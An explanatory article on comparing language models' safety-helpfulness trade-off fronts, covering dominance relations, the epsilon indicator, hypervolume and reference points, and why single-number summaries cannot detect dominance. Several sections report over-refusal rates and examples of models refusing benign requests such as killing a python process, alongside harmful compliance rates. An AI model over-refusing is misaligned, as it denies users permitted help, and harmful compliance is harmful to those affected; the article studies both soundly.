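# Comparing noisy safety-helpfulness trade-off curves of language models

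## Safety scores, helpfulness scores and the curve between them

A large language model is a program that writes replies to users' messages. Its developers train it to refuse or deflect requests whose answers would help someone do harm, and to answer other requests usefully. These aims conflict often enough that researchers measure them separately, with a safety score and a helpfulness score. Most models and training methods have something that can be adjusted, such as how readily the model refuses, and each setting gives a different pair of scores. The pairs form a trade-off curve when plotted with safety on one axis and helpfulness on the other.

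Papers that propose a new training method commonly report that its curve lies outside the curves of older methods, so that a user gets more helpfulness for the same safety. Every score would differ a little if someone repeated the experiment, so the measurements may not support such a claim. The claim's meaning is also unclear when two curves cross, because each method is then more helpful at some levels of safety.

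### What the two scores measure

The simplest safety score is the share of harmful requests that a model handles safely. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports a "harmless response rate", the percentage of harmful prompts, across 16 policy areas and seven languages, where the reply did not further the requested harm. Both refusals and safe redirections count as harmless. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a "safe completion rate", the share of replies that the company's safety policies allow. These scores depend on the prompts as well as the model. OpenAI built its prompts around cases that its existing models handled badly, so its scores are a poor guide to how often ordinary users encounter failures.

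The simplest helpfulness score is the share of benign requests that a model answers, which is 100% minus its over-refusal rate. Researchers usually measure it on benign prompts that look dangerous, since almost any model will answer an obviously harmless request. *ROK-FORTRESS* (Lee, Maurya et al., 2026) pairs each of 1,235 harmful prompts with a benign prompt that has similar keywords but an innocent purpose, so a model that reacts to vocabulary alone will fail on one of the two.

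The share of requests answered counts a low-effort answer the same as a good one. Two other measures, win rate and reward, account for quality. A win rate is the share of prompts on which a judge prefers the model's answer to a rival's. A reward is a score from a reward model, a second model trained on human preferences to grade answers. This score has no natural zero or maximum. Some papers combine measures. For example, *ShallowDefend* (2026) plots helpfulness as the average of the share of benign prompts answered and a rescaled grade for conversation quality.

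Many publications report failure rates instead of success rates, so the reader has to convert them. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, used judge models to sort the answers of 21 openly available models into refusals, safe compliance and unsafe compliance. Their over-refusal rate is the probability that a model refuses a benign prompt, and their harmful compliance rate is the probability that it gives an unsafe answer to a toxic one. Subtracting the harmful compliance rate and the over-refusal rate from 100 gives a (safety, helpfulness) pair, in which higher values are better. The pairs for four of the models on the OR-Bench test set are as follows.

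| Model | Harmful compliance | Over-refusal | (safety, helpfulness) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.30% | 11.12% | (99.70, 88.88) |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.16% | 0.80% | (99.84, 99.20) |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 29.71% | 0.26% | (70.29, 99.74) |
| Airavata-7B | 11.70% | 40.70% | (88.30, 59.30) |

Each row is an operating point: one setting of a model or method, with its safety score and its helpfulness score.

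### Why refusing more moves both scores

The request "How to kill a python process", an example from *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), is about stopping a computer program, but a model that has learned to treat "kill" as a sign of harm may refuse it. Suppose a model gives every request a suspicion value and refuses those above a threshold. If the developer lowers the threshold, the model still refuses everything it refused before, along with some further requests. As long as a refusal always counts as safe and unhelpful, this change can't reduce the safety score or raise the helpfulness score. The amount of helpfulness lost for each point of safety gained depends on how well the suspicion values separate harmful requests from benign ones. With perfect separation, some threshold would give 100 on both scores.

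Experiments on real models show much the same pattern. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) adjusted a model's internal activity in directions that make refusal more likely, increasing the strength step by step. Refusals of harmful and benign prompts both rose over the range. The gap between them was widest at intermediate strengths and closed as the strength grew further, as expected of a model approaching the point where it refuses everything.

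The pattern also appears in agents, which are models that take actions through software tools. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (Plaut, 2026) uses a benchmark of 144 simulated tasks in which a judge model grades safety and helpfulness from 0 to 3. An agent that refuses outright typically gets 3 for safety and 0 for helpfulness. An agent that gathers information to find a safe approach before acting typically gets 3 for both, so the grading does not force a trade-off. Yet when Plaut trained four models on safety alone, on helpfulness alone, on one after the other, and on both together, the changes in the two scores fell close to a single downward-sloping line (R² = 0.77, so the line accounts for 77% of the variation). The simple threshold argument fails on one of the benchmark's tasks, sending firefighters to a burning building, because refusing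 may be the unsafe choice.

The more cautious of two different models is not necessarily the safer one. Al Hasan and Biswas found almost no correlation between over-refusal and harmful compliance across their 21 models (r = −0.032). Airavata refuses two-fifths of the benign prompts and still complies with more than a tenth of the toxic ones. *SSP-Bench* (2026), by contrast, found a rank correlation of 0.836 between models' safety scores and their over-refusal rates. The two studies used different prompts, and several models in the first had harmful compliance close to zero, which may have left little variation in which to detect a correlation. Neither result shows how one model's scores would change if its developer made it more cautious, because that requires changing the setting and measuring the same model again.

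### How researchers trace a curve

One way to trace the curve is to train on a weighted sum of two rewards, *w* times the reward for harmlessness plus (1 − *w*) times the reward for helpfulness, and vary *w*. Lee, Cho and Park (2026), in *Which Preferences to Train On?*, trained a single model that takes the weights from its prompt, in words such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful". They then swept *w* from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, which gives eleven operating points. Asked which animals one can hunt for fun, the model lists deer and ducks at *w* = 0, adds advice about laws and licences at *w* = 0.5, and refuses at *w* = 1. An older method trains a separate model for every weight, which in their comparison took 102 hours of processor time, against 9 for the single model. Training separate models also gives each point on the curve its own random variation from training, whereas the points from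 a single model share the same variation. *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (2026) uses only five weights, between 0.2 and 0.8, so its curves stop short of the extremes.

A second way is to vary the training mixture. *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026) trained models on difficult harmful prompts alone, and then on the same prompts with an equal number of benign prompts phrased like attacks. On the larger model, adding the benign prompts raised the success rate of one set of attacks by 3 to 5 percentage points and cut refusals of plain benign prompts from about a third to about a sixth. *DataRx* (2026) varied the share of safety examples in training for a mathematics task. More safety data generally increased both safety and over-refusal, but with examples from the BeaverTails dataset, safety got worse as the share grew, possibly because the examples were poor.

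Moving a refusal threshold takes less compute because it needs no new training. The model in *Refusal Tokens* (2024) can begin its reply with a special marker that commits it to refusing, and the developer sets the score the marker must reach before the model emits it. The paper varied this threshold from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. A similar sweep in *RISA* (2026) showed that a higher threshold slightly reduced over-refusal but could weaken protection against harmful prompts. It also showed that one hand-picked threshold does not suit every model.

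A released model usually gives a single operating point, because its developer has already chosen the setting. Sometimes there are two, as when Anthropic tests its models with and without the instructions they receive in its consumer app. Those instructions raised Fable 5.1's safety score from 94.67 to 99.53 and lowered its helpfulness score from 100 to 99.66. The other three Claude models with both measurements also became safer and less helpful with the instructions.

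One point per model is enough to compare two models when one does better on one score and no worse on the other. OpenAI reports this kind of "Pareto improvement" for GPT-6 Astra over GPT-5.6 and GPT-5.5. The scores disagree in Anthropic's tests of cyber-related coding requests, where Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also over-refused more. Sonnet 5 might be better at telling malicious requests from legitimate ones, or it might be about as good and set more cautiously. Distinguishing these explanations takes more than one point per model, and a curve for each might be enough.

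### Fronts, goals and three example fronts

A sweep often produces operating points that nobody would choose, because another setting does at least as well on both scores. The front of a model or run excludes these points and includes only those that none of its other points matches or beats on both scores. A goal is a pair of targets, one for safety and one for helpfulness. A front attains a goal if at least one of its points reaches both.

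Three invented fronts, in percent, make this concrete.

| Front | Operating points (safety, helpfulness) |
|---|---|
| A | (90, 60), (80, 75), (60, 85) |
| B | (85, 55), (75, 70), (55, 80) |
| C | (98, 58), (70, 80) |

Front A attains the goal (75, 70), because its point (80, 75) reaches both targets. It does not attain (85, 65), because (90, 60) falls short on helpfulness and (80, 75) falls short on safety. Nobody has measured a setting between these two points, but joining them with a straight line on a chart would make (85, 65) look attained, since it would lie just inside the line. A developer could get close to the middle of the line by sending a random half of requests to each setting, but that mixture would be a further operating point with its own scores.

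Safety is on the horizontal axis and helpfulness is on the vertical axis, so points farther up and to the right are better. Front A lies above and to the right of front B everywhere, but it crosses front C.

### Where the noise comes from, and how to describe it

The example fronts are exact because they are invented, but measured fronts are inexact for four reasons. First, training starts from random numbers and takes its data in random order, so a new run (repeating the whole procedure with a new random seed) yields a different model and a different front. Second, the test prompts are a sample of the requests a model could receive, and another sample would give different scores. Third, models normally pick their words partly at random, so the same model may refuse a prompt once and answer it the next time. Fourth, the judge (the model, classifier or person that labels each answer as safe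 or helpful) makes mistakes.

The standard error of a score is the typical distance between the score and its true value over repeated measurements with fresh samples. For a percentage *p* from *n* independent prompts, it is √(*p*(100 − *p*)/*n*). If the safety score of 90 on front A came from 400 prompts, its standard error would be √(90 × 10/400) = 1.5 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either side of the score, here from 87 to 93. Over many repetitions, 95% of intervals built this way would contain the true value. Halving the standard error takes four times as many prompts. The formula covers only random variation in the prompts and the answers to them, so the standard error can be very small even when it is very uncertain what a second training run would have produced.

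A p-value is the probability that, if two methods did not really differ, chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one observed. A small p-value is evidence that the methods differ. It is not the probability that they are equal, and a large p-value does not show that they are.

The bootstrap estimates uncertainty without a formula. With 400 graded prompts, one draws 400 at random with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all, and recomputes the score. One repeats this thousands of times and uses the spread of the scores as the uncertainty. Plaut used a hierarchical version, which resamples at the levels of tasks, judges and training seeds. By that method, an average of 84% of the gain from safety training survived later helpfulness training, with a 95% interval from 79% to 90% at one of the two training settings. The bootstrap can only reuse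 data already collected, so with Plaut's three seeds it gives at best a rough idea of how much a fourth might differ.

A permutation test computes a p-value by shuffling the method names attached to the runs. If two methods do not differ, the names are interchangeable. The test reassigns them in every possible way, or in many random ways, and the p-value is the fraction of assignments that give a difference at least as large as the real one. With three runs of each method, there are 20 possible assignments. If the new method's three runs all scored above the old method's three, only the real assignment gives a difference that large, so the p-value for the claim that the new method is better is 1/20, or 0.05. This is the smallest p-value that three runs per method can give, however large the difference.

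## When one front is better than another

A p-value for the claim that one method is better than another means little without a definition of "better". If each method has a single score, the one with the higher score is better. But a front has several operating points with two scores each, so one front can be better than another at some points and worse at others.

### Dominance between points and between fronts

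One operating point weakly dominates another if it scores at least as high on both safety and helpfulness. It dominates the other if it also scores higher on at least one of them, which is the "Pareto improvement" that OpenAI reports for GPT-6 Astra. It strictly dominates the other if it scores higher on both. With the safety score written first, (90, 60) strictly dominates (85, 55). It also dominates (90, 55), but not strictly, because the safety scores are equal. Neither (90, 60) nor (80, 75) dominates the other, because the first is safer and the second is more helpful.

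Zitzler, Thiele and colleagues extended these relations to whole fronts in *Performance Assessment of Multiobjective Optimizers* (2003). They studied evolutionary algorithms, which search for good designs by repeatedly varying and selecting candidates and also produce a set of trade-offs. For scores where higher is better, their relations are as follows.

| Relation | Condition |
|---|---|
| A strictly dominates B | For every point of B, A has a point that is higher on both scores |
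| A dominates B | For every point of B, A has a point at least as high on both scores and higher on at least one |
| A is better than B | A weakly dominates B, and B does not weakly dominate A |
| A weakly dominates B | For every point of B, A has a point at least as high on both scores |
| A and B are incomparable | Neither front weakly dominates the other |

Each of the first three relations implies the one below it. In the running example, front A strictly dominates front B, because for each point of B there is a point of A that is 5 percentage points higher on both scores. If B's first point were (90, 55) instead of (85, 55), A would still dominate B, but not strictly. A is also better than a copy of itself without the point (60, 85), because A offers one more choice. But A does not dominate that copy, because the other two points are the same in both.

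One good reason to adopt "better" as the standard is that a training method that reproduced every operating point of an older method and added a useful new one would be an improvement, but would fail a test that required dominance. Zitzler and colleagues found that most papers in their field implicitly used "better" in this sense.

Front C, with points (98, 58) and (70, 80), is incomparable with both A and B. No point of A is as safe as (98, 58), and no point of C matches or beats A's point (80, 75) on both scores. C comes closer to weakly dominating B, since it weakly dominates two of B's three points, all except (75, 70).

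A weakly dominates B exactly when A attains every goal that B attains, where a goal is a pair of targets for safety and helpfulness. If A matches or beats each point of B, it attains every goal that B attains. Conversely, each point of B is itself a goal that B attains, so if A attains all of B's goals, it matches or beats each point of B. A is better than B exactly when it also attains at least one goal that B does not.

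### Measuring the difference with the epsilon indicator

The relations do not give the size of a difference. For that, Zitzler and colleagues recommend the epsilon indicator, which is a pairwise indicator, meaning a number computed from two fronts together. Its additive version, *I*(A, B), is the smallest number of percentage points that one would have to add to both scores of every point in A for A to weakly dominate B. It is negative if A has room to spare. The formula is

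*I*(A, B) = max over *b* in B of [ min over *a* in A of max( safety(*b*) − safety(*a*), helpfulness(*b*) − helpfulness(*a*) ) ].

The innermost maximum is the amount by which one point of A falls short of one point of B on the score where the shortfall is larger. The minimum picks the point of A that comes closest to matching that point of B, and the outer maximum picks the point of B that is hardest for A to match. The shortfalls for A against C are as follows.

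| Point of C | From (90, 60) | From (80, 75) | From (60, 85) | Smallest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (98, 58) | 8 | 18 | 38 | 8 |
| (70, 80) | 20 | 5 | 10 | 5 |

The larger of the two smallest shortfalls is 8, so *I*(A, C) = 8. In the other direction, C needs 2 more percentage points to match (90, 60), 10 to match (80, 75) and 5 to match (60, 85), so *I*(C, A) = 10. For A and B, *I*(A, B) = −5 and *I*(B, A) = 5.

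A is better than B exactly when *I*(A, B) ≤ 0 and *I*(B, A) > 0, for example when *I*(A, B) = −5 and *I*(B, A) = 5. Two positive values, such as 8 and 10, mean the fronts are incomparable, and two zeros mean they are identical. A negative *I*(A, B) means A strictly dominates B. The indicator can't distinguish "dominates" from "better", since both can give a zero in one direction and a positive number in the other.

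A negative value also gives a margin for error. Since *I*(A, B) = −5, A would still weakly dominate B even if each score were off by up to 2.5 percentage points in either direction.

The sizes of the indicator values depend on the units, so 8 and 10 don't show that A is slightly ahead of C. If researchers graded helpfulness out of 10 instead of 100, the same results would give *I*(A, C) = 8 and *I*(C, A) = 1.7, and C would seem to be ahead. The signs would stay the same, because stretching an axis never changes which of two scores is higher. The original version of the indicator avoids this problem by using ratios instead of differences, but it requires positive scores with a meaningful zero, which reward-model scores don't have.

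Ranking incomparable fronts by the smaller value can produce a cycle. In an example adapted from *On Set-Based Multiobjective Optimization*, by Zitzler, Thiele and Bader, three fronts share the point (60, 100). Front P adds (100, 20), front Q adds (85, 50) and front R adds (75, 70). R needs 10 percentage points to match Q, while Q needs 15 to match R, so R ranks ahead of Q. Q ranks ahead of P, because Q needs 15 points to match P and P needs 25 to match Q. But P ranks ahead of R, because P needs 15 points to match R and R needs 25 to match P.

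A simpler pairwise indicator, coverage, is the share of one front's points that the other front weakly dominates. It can also show that A is "better" than B, because A weakly dominates all of B's points and B does not weakly dominate all of A's. However, it does not measure distance, and for A and C it is zero in both directions. Comparing *t* methods with any pairwise indicator also takes *t*(*t* − 1) values, which is 20 for five methods.

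### Fronts with different ranges, and single models

Suppose a front D consists of (92, 62) and (82, 77). Each is 2 percentage points above a point of A on both scores, but D has nothing as helpful as A's (60, 85). The indicator gives *I*(A, D) = 2 and *I*(D, A) = 8, so the fronts are incomparable. D's method may be unable to reach 85% helpfulness, or the researchers may never have tried a permissive enough setting. The second explanation is a real possibility for sweeps such as the one in *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives*, which left out the most extreme weights.

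Anyone can build a system that refuses everything, which scores (100, 0) if refusals count as safe and unhelpful, so it is fair to add that point to the cautious end of every front. Hu, Bieker and colleagues (2024) do something similar in *RouterBench* to compare routers, which are programs that choose a language model for each prompt to balance cost against quality. They extend each router's curve downwards by mixing in a null model with zero cost and zero quality, and upwards by spending extra money without improving quality.

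A deployer can make any model refuse more by putting a filter in front of it, but a filter can't extend the front at the helpful end, because it can't make the model give good answers to requests that it refuses. The claim should therefore cover only the range that both sweeps covered. D attains every goal that A attains as long as the helpfulness target is at most 77.

A single released model is the extreme case of a short range. It weakly dominates a whole front only if it at least matches both the front's highest safety and its highest helpfulness. For A, this means scoring at least (90, 85), which none of A's own settings comes near. But a curve weakly dominates a single model if just one of its points is at least as safe and as helpful. The comparison therefore favours the method with more tested settings.

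A released model that scores (85, 65) is incomparable with A, because A's (90, 60) setting is less helpful and its (80, 75) setting is less safe. The result might change if researchers tested A's method at a setting between those two, and it would change if a deployer were allowed to combine them.

### Mixing two settings at random

A deployer can randomly send each prompt to one of two settings, choosing the first with probability λ. The expected safety score is then λ times the first setting's safety plus (1 − λ) times the second's. The same holds for helpfulness, because both scores are averages over prompts. As λ goes from 0 to 1, the mixture moves along the straight line between the two settings' points. Provost and Fawcett, in *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments*, use this construction for classifiers (programs that sort cases into two classes), and Hu and colleagues use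 it for language models.

An even mixture of A's first two settings scores (85, 67.5), which dominates the released model at (85, 65). Sending five-sevenths of the prompts to C's (98, 58) setting and the rest to its (70, 80) setting scores (90, 64.3), which dominates A's point (90, 60). At a safety score of 80, though, C's mixture has a helpfulness score of 72.1, below A's 75. An even mixture of A's (80, 75) and (60, 85) settings scores (70, 80), the same as C's second point. The fronts remain incomparable because no mixture of A's settings has a safety score above 90, while C reaches 98. A's epsilon value stays at 8 and C's falls from 10 to 5, so C now needs the smaller improvement.

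Mixing also makes some settings redundant. On a front with points (90, 60), (80, 65) and (60, 85), the middle point is worse than a mixture of the outer two, which reaches (80, 68.3). The points that no mixture beats lie on the convex hull, the outline of a string pulled tight around the outside of the front. According to *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014), a user needs only the hull if random choices are acceptable. Otherwise, the user may need any point on the full front.

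Random choices are acceptable only if the deployer cares about averages over all prompts. Suppose a company serves many client firms and assigns each of them at random to (90, 60) or (80, 75). The average safety score is 85, but if every contract requires at least 85, the company breaks half of its contracts. *Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Decision Making* (2019) formally distinguishes the utility of the average outcome from the average utility of separate outcomes. Straight lines between points are valid when the deployer cares about the utility of the average outcome, but they can mislead when each outcome is judged separately.

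Users who can try again are a more serious problem for safety. *Attainability and Optimality* (2022) describes a bank that tosses a coin for loan applicants whose credit scores fall between two thresholds. An applicant who can ask repeatedly will eventually be approved, so in effect only the lower threshold matters. With C's mixture, each prompt has a two-in-seven chance of reaching the permissive setting, so someone who sends the same harmful prompt ten times has about a 97% chance of reaching it at least once. The mixture is therefore hardly safer against persistent attackers than the permissive setting, which scores 70 for safety. It is also less helpful to ordinary users who ask once, scoring 64.3 compared with 80 for the permissive setting.

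The deployer could make the coin toss repeatable by computing it from the prompt's text, so that identical prompts always go to the same setting. Wu, Chen and Liu (2022), in *Metric-Fair Classifier Derandomization*, analysed a standard method of this kind for classifiers and proved that it can treat nearly identical inputs almost as differently as independent coin tosses would. An attacker might then get a new toss by changing a word. Wu, Chen and Liu also object that random classifiers are unfair, because the same person may get different decisions at different times.

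For agents, *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) shows that expected scores mix linearly when the agent's complete sequences of actions are a mixture of those the two settings produce. Tossing the coin once per task satisfies this condition. Tossing it before every action can produce sequences that neither setting would produce alone, so the expected scores need not lie on the line between the two settings' scores.

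Even where random mixing is acceptable, it is a crude way to combine two settings. *Active Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (2018) reports the objection that random decisions waste available information. A router could use the prompt to send suspicious requests to the cautious setting and the rest to the permissive one, and so do better than the straight line given by random mixing. Hu and colleagues therefore count a router as significant only if it outperforms the best random mixture. But good routing is not easy. *LLMRouterBench* (2026) tested ten routing methods on 33 models and found that several recent ones, including commercial products, did not reliably outperform a simple baseline. Those methods routed for quality and cost, and routing for safety may be easier or harder.

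For a public chatbot, then, the measured points are the right basis for comparison, because the lines between them overstate safety. Mixing is reasonable when each prompt arrives once and only the totals matter, as when a company runs a fixed batch of documents through a model.

### Users who care about one region

Many deployers have a minimum safety score in mind and want the most helpful setting that meets it. They can read this setting off the fronts without using the concept of dominance.

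| Minimum safety | Best helpfulness, A | Best helpfulness, B | Best helpfulness, C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95 | none | none | 58 |
| 85 | 60 | 55 | 58 |
| 75 | 75 | 70 | 58 |
| 65 | 75 | 70 | 80 |
| 55 | 85 | 80 | 80 |

A is necessarily ahead of B at every required safety score that either can meet. The lead between A and C changes three times. A deployer who needs a safety score of 75 should choose A, even though C is ahead at 95. When neither front dominates, deployers can also choose by taking a weighted average of safety and helpfulness. With 40% of the weight on safety, A's best setting averages 77 and C's averages 76. With equal weights, C leads by 78 to 77.5.

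A claim that covers every user requires dominance. If A weakly dominates B, anyone who prefers higher scores can do at least as well with A, whatever minimum scores they require and however they weight safety and helpfulness. Often no such claim can be made. Provost and Fawcett reviewed comparisons of classifiers on curves that trade detected cases against false alarms, much as a refusal threshold trades safety against helpfulness. None of six medical data sets had a classifier that was best along the whole curve, and only one of ten data sets from a public repository did.

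Incomparable fronts need not be equally useful. *Quality Assessment of Pareto Set Approximations* (Zitzler, Knowles and Thiele, 2008) gives an example of two incomparable fronts, one of which would serve a user better in most situations. That judgment depends on an assumption about what users want, and it holds only for users who fit the assumption. The same applies to a claim that one front is better in a particular region of the curve. Researchers have to choose the region based on the deployer's needs before they see the results, because picking the safety level afterwards would let them make either A or C the winner.

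## Why scores computed on one front cannot detect dominance

A unary indicator is a number computed from one front alone. No unary indicator, or finite set of them, can show in every case whether one front is better than another. Researchers still use them more often than pairwise indicators, such as the epsilon indicator. With a unary indicator, ten methods need only ten values, which fit in one column of a table. Hypervolume, one of the most popular, is the area of goals that a front attains above a chosen reference point.

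### Why a single number fails

In the running example, front A has the points (90, 60), (80, 75) and (60, 85). It is better than front B, whose points are each 5 lower on both scores. Front C, with the points (98, 58) and (70, 80), is incomparable with both A and B.

No indicator computed on one front at a time can be higher for one front than for another exactly when the first front is better. Such an indicator would have to be equal for incomparable fronts, because neither is better than the other. Suppose front A is better than front B, and front C is incomparable to both. A and B would each have the same value as C, and therefore the same value as each other, but A should have a higher value than B because it is better.

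The argument no longer works with two indicators, because incomparable fronts do not have to tie. A researcher might measure how close each front comes to an ideal and how varied its points are, and call one front better only if it wins on both. A and C could then win on one each. Zitzler and colleagues proved that no combination of distance and diversity can capture everything that matters about a front, although many studies of evolutionary algorithms have combined the two to try to do so.

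### Theorem 1

The proof covers any finite list of unary indicators and any rule that uses their values on two fronts, X and Y, to determine, yes or no, whether X is better than Y. The rule might be "yes if X has the higher hypervolume", or something far more complicated.

A rule is compatible with "better" if X really is better than Y whenever the rule answers yes. It is complete if it answers yes whenever X is better than Y. Either property is easy to get alone, since a rule that always answers no is compatible and a rule that always answers yes is complete. By Theorem 1, no rule based on a finite list of unary indicators is both compatible and complete when there are two or more objectives (here safety and helpfulness) measured on a continuous scale. This holds even if the scale is limited to values between 0 and 100.

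The proof assumes that a suitable list and rule exist and derives a contradiction by counting fronts. The points whose safety is between 60 and 90 and whose two scores add up to 150, such as (70, 80) and (80, 70), form a line segment. Of any two points on the segment, one is safer and the other is more helpful, so neither dominates the other. Any set of points from the segment is therefore a front, whether it has two points or infinitely many.

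Two different fronts on the segment can't have the same list of indicator values. Suppose that at least one of them has several points. Then we can label the fronts X and Y so that X has several points, including a point *z* that Y lacks. X is better than *z* alone because it contains *z* and other points. Y is not better than *z* alone, because no other point on the segment is at least as good as *z* on both scores. For example, X could be (70, 80) and (80, 70), Y could be (75, 75), and *z* could be (80, 70). The rule must return yes when comparing X with *z* and no when comparing Y with *z*. If X and Y had the same list, the rule would receive the same input both times and have to return the same answer.

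If X and Y have one point each, pick a third point *w* from the segment. The front made up of X and *w* is better than X but not better than Y. The rule must again give different answers, so X and Y must have different lists.

But there are not enough lists. We can pack several numbers into one by alternating their digits, so there are only as many lists as real numbers, which is also the number of points on the segment. There are more selections of points than points, because Georg Cantor proved that every set, even an infinite one, has more selections than members. To see why, suppose we match every point with a selection, and then collect all the points that do not belong to their matched selections. This collection is itself a selection, but no point can be matched with it, because that point would belong to the collection exactly when it did not. There are therefore more fronts than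 lists, so at least two fronts must share a list, which contradicts the previous step.

An infinite list of scores avoids the contradiction. Researchers could record, for every possible goal, whether each front attains it, then compare the records goal by goal to see whether one front is better than another. The empirical attainment function of a single front is such a record.

### Real fronts have few points

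Strictly speaking, Theorem 1 does not apply to benchmark results, because its proof relies on fronts with infinitely many points and no experiment produces those. The sweep by Lee, Cho and Park gives at most eleven points. With 400 harmful prompts and 400 benign ones, each benchmark score can take only 401 values, which leaves about 10^240 possible fronts. In principle, one could number them all and use each front's number as its score.

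Zitzler and colleagues concede in their Corollary 1 that a single number is enough to detect dominance if no front has more than some fixed number of points, and they show how to construct it. Front A's six scores, for example, are 0.90, 0.60, 0.80, 0.75, 0.60 and 0.85. Putting all the first decimal digits before all the second ones gives 0.968768000505. Anyone who knows the procedure can recover the six scores from this code, do the same for another front, and check which is better.

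The code cannot measure quality, because a higher code does not mean a better front. Removing the point (80, 75) makes A worse, but the procedure then fills the gap by repeating the first point, and the code rises to 0.969668000005. Averaging codes over several training runs does not help either, because the average of the codes for A and B decodes to roughly (92, 17), (37, 27) and (67, 37), which looks like neither front. The code only stores all the scores in another form, so the reader still has to compare the fronts.

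Researchers want indicators that respect dominance, so that if front X weakly dominates front Y, X scores at least as high as Y on every indicator. To detect dominance, the converse must also hold, so that X weakly dominates Y whenever X scores at least as high on every indicator. By Theorem 2, meeting both conditions takes at least as many indicators as there are objectives, even if every front is a single point.

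Neither of the (safety, helpfulness) points (90, 60) and (80, 75) weakly dominates the other, because each is better on one measure. But a single indicator assigns one number to each point, so one point must score at least as high as the other. This would wrongly imply that it weakly dominates the other.

Two indicators are not enough for three objectives. Suppose they were enough for safety, helpfulness and speed. Fix the speed, and let safety and helpfulness vary within a square. Both indicators must be higher at the square's best corner than at its worst. Otherwise one of them would be constant over the whole square, and the other would have to determine dominance by itself, which a single number can't do for two objectives. The indicator values at the two corners therefore define a rectangle with positive area. Rectangles for different speeds can't overlap, because then the best corner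 at the lower speed would weakly dominate the worst corner at the higher speed, even though it is slower. Each possible speed has its own rectangle, so there are as many rectangles as real numbers. But each rectangle contains a point whose coordinates are both fractions, and there are fewer such points than real numbers, which contradicts the fact that the rectangles don't overlap.

Fronts with several points need more indicators still. Take four points, none of which dominates another. Let F be the front with every point except *p*, and G the front with every point except *q*. F does not weakly dominate *p*, so at least one indicator must be lower for F than for *p* alone. In the same way, at least one must be lower for G than for *q* alone. These can't be the same indicator *I*, because G includes *p* and F includes *q*, which would give

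*I*(F) < *I*(*p*) ≤ *I*(G) < *I*(*q*) ≤ *I*(F).

Each of the four points therefore needs its own indicator. By the same reasoning, fronts of up to eleven points need at least twelve indicators, far more than the two or three that a paper might print. One list that works is a front's best helpfulness at each possible safety score, which is 401 numbers when there are 400 harmful prompts. Comparing two such lists entry by entry is equivalent to comparing the fronts.

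### Weaker guarantees

Zitzler and colleagues also showed that a finite set of unary indicators can avoid false positives if it is allowed to miss most of the cases in which one front is better. For example, a researcher could record the lowest and highest scores in each front, counting safety and helpfulness together. If X's lowest score is above Y's highest, X strictly dominates Y. The two numbers are 60 and 90 for A, and 55 and 85 for B. Since 60 is not above 85, the rule does not detect that A strictly dominates B. The rule will seldom be useful for trade-off curves, which usually have a low score at each end. Zitzler and colleagues left open whether another finite set could detect every case of strict dominance without any false positives.

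The other option is to claim only that X is "not worse" than Y, meaning that Y is not better than X. X may then be better than Y or incomparable with it. A finite set of indicators can support this claim whenever X is better, and hypervolume alone is enough.

### Hypervolume and its reference point

*The Hypervolume Indicator* (Guerreiro, Fonseca and Paquete, 2020) defines hypervolume as the size of the region that a front weakly dominates, bounded by a reference point. With two scores, it is an area that can be calculated by adding rectangles. Front A attains helpfulness of 85 for safety targets up to 60, 75 for targets from 60 to 80, and 60 for targets from 80 to 90. With (0, 0) as the reference point, its hypervolume is 60 × 85 + 20 × 75 + 10 × 60 = 7,200. Front C's is 70 × 80 + 28 × 58 = 7,224.

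If front X is better than front Y, X attains every goal that Y attains and some others, so X has the larger area. A front with the larger area therefore can't be the worse one. This requires every point to be above the reference point on both scores, since other points add nothing to the area. For instance, a system that refuses everything scores (100, 0) and adds nothing to an area measured from (0, 0).

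The reasoning does not work in reverse. C has a larger area from (0, 0) than A but is not better than A. Many papers nonetheless reason in reverse. For example, *HEMO* (2026), a paper on combinatorial optimisation, states that a larger hypervolume indicates a better front, with no exception for fronts that cross.

When fronts do cross, the choice of reference point can decide the winner.

| Reference point | A | B | C |
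|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 7,200 | 6,350 | 7,224 |
| (8, 8) | 5,864 | 5,094 | 5,864 |
| (50, 0) | 2,950 | 2,350 | 3,224 |
| (0, 50) | 2,700 | 2,100 | 2,324 |
| (50, 50) | 950 | 600 | 824 |

A is ahead of B in every row, as it must be. A and C swap ranks because C's main advantage is at the safe end, where it reaches a safety score of 98 and A reaches only 90. Measured from (0, 0), this advantage is a strip 8 wide and 58 high, with an area of 464. Most of the strip covers goals such as 95% safety with 10% helpfulness, which few deployers would want. Measured from (50, 50), the strip is only 8 high and has an area of 64.

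Hypervolume from (0, 0), divided by 10,000, is the share of all goals (pairs of targets between 0 and 100) that a front attains. It is therefore a fair summary for someone who thinks every goal is equally likely to matter. A attains 72.00% of these goals and C attains 72.24%. Deployers who would never accept less than 50% on either score care only about goals with both targets at or above that level, and A attains 38% of those while C attains 33%.

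*Reinvestigating the R2 Indicator Achieving Pareto Compliance by Integration* (Schäpermeier and Kerschke, 2024) describes the general dilemma in choosing a reference point. A distant reference point gives a lot of weight to the ends of the front, while a close one leaves out any points beyond it. With the reference point at (60, 60), for example, C's point (98, 58) adds nothing to C's score, although 98 is the highest safety score on any of the three fronts.

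A common solution is to derive the reference point from the results. For scores where higher is better, *On Scalability of Multi-Objective Evolutionary Algorithms on Combinatorial Optimisation Problems* (2026) takes the range of each score among the best points found and sets the reference point a tenth of that range below the lowest value. Pooling the best points of A, B and C puts the reference point at (56.2, 55.3). Measured from there, A leads C by 554 to 416.

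Now suppose the researchers add a baseline system that refuses everything. Its score of (100, 0) moves the reference point to (56, −8.5), and C leads A by 3,101 to 2,729, although neither A nor C has changed. It is safer to choose the reference point before seeing any results, based on the lowest scores a deployer would accept.

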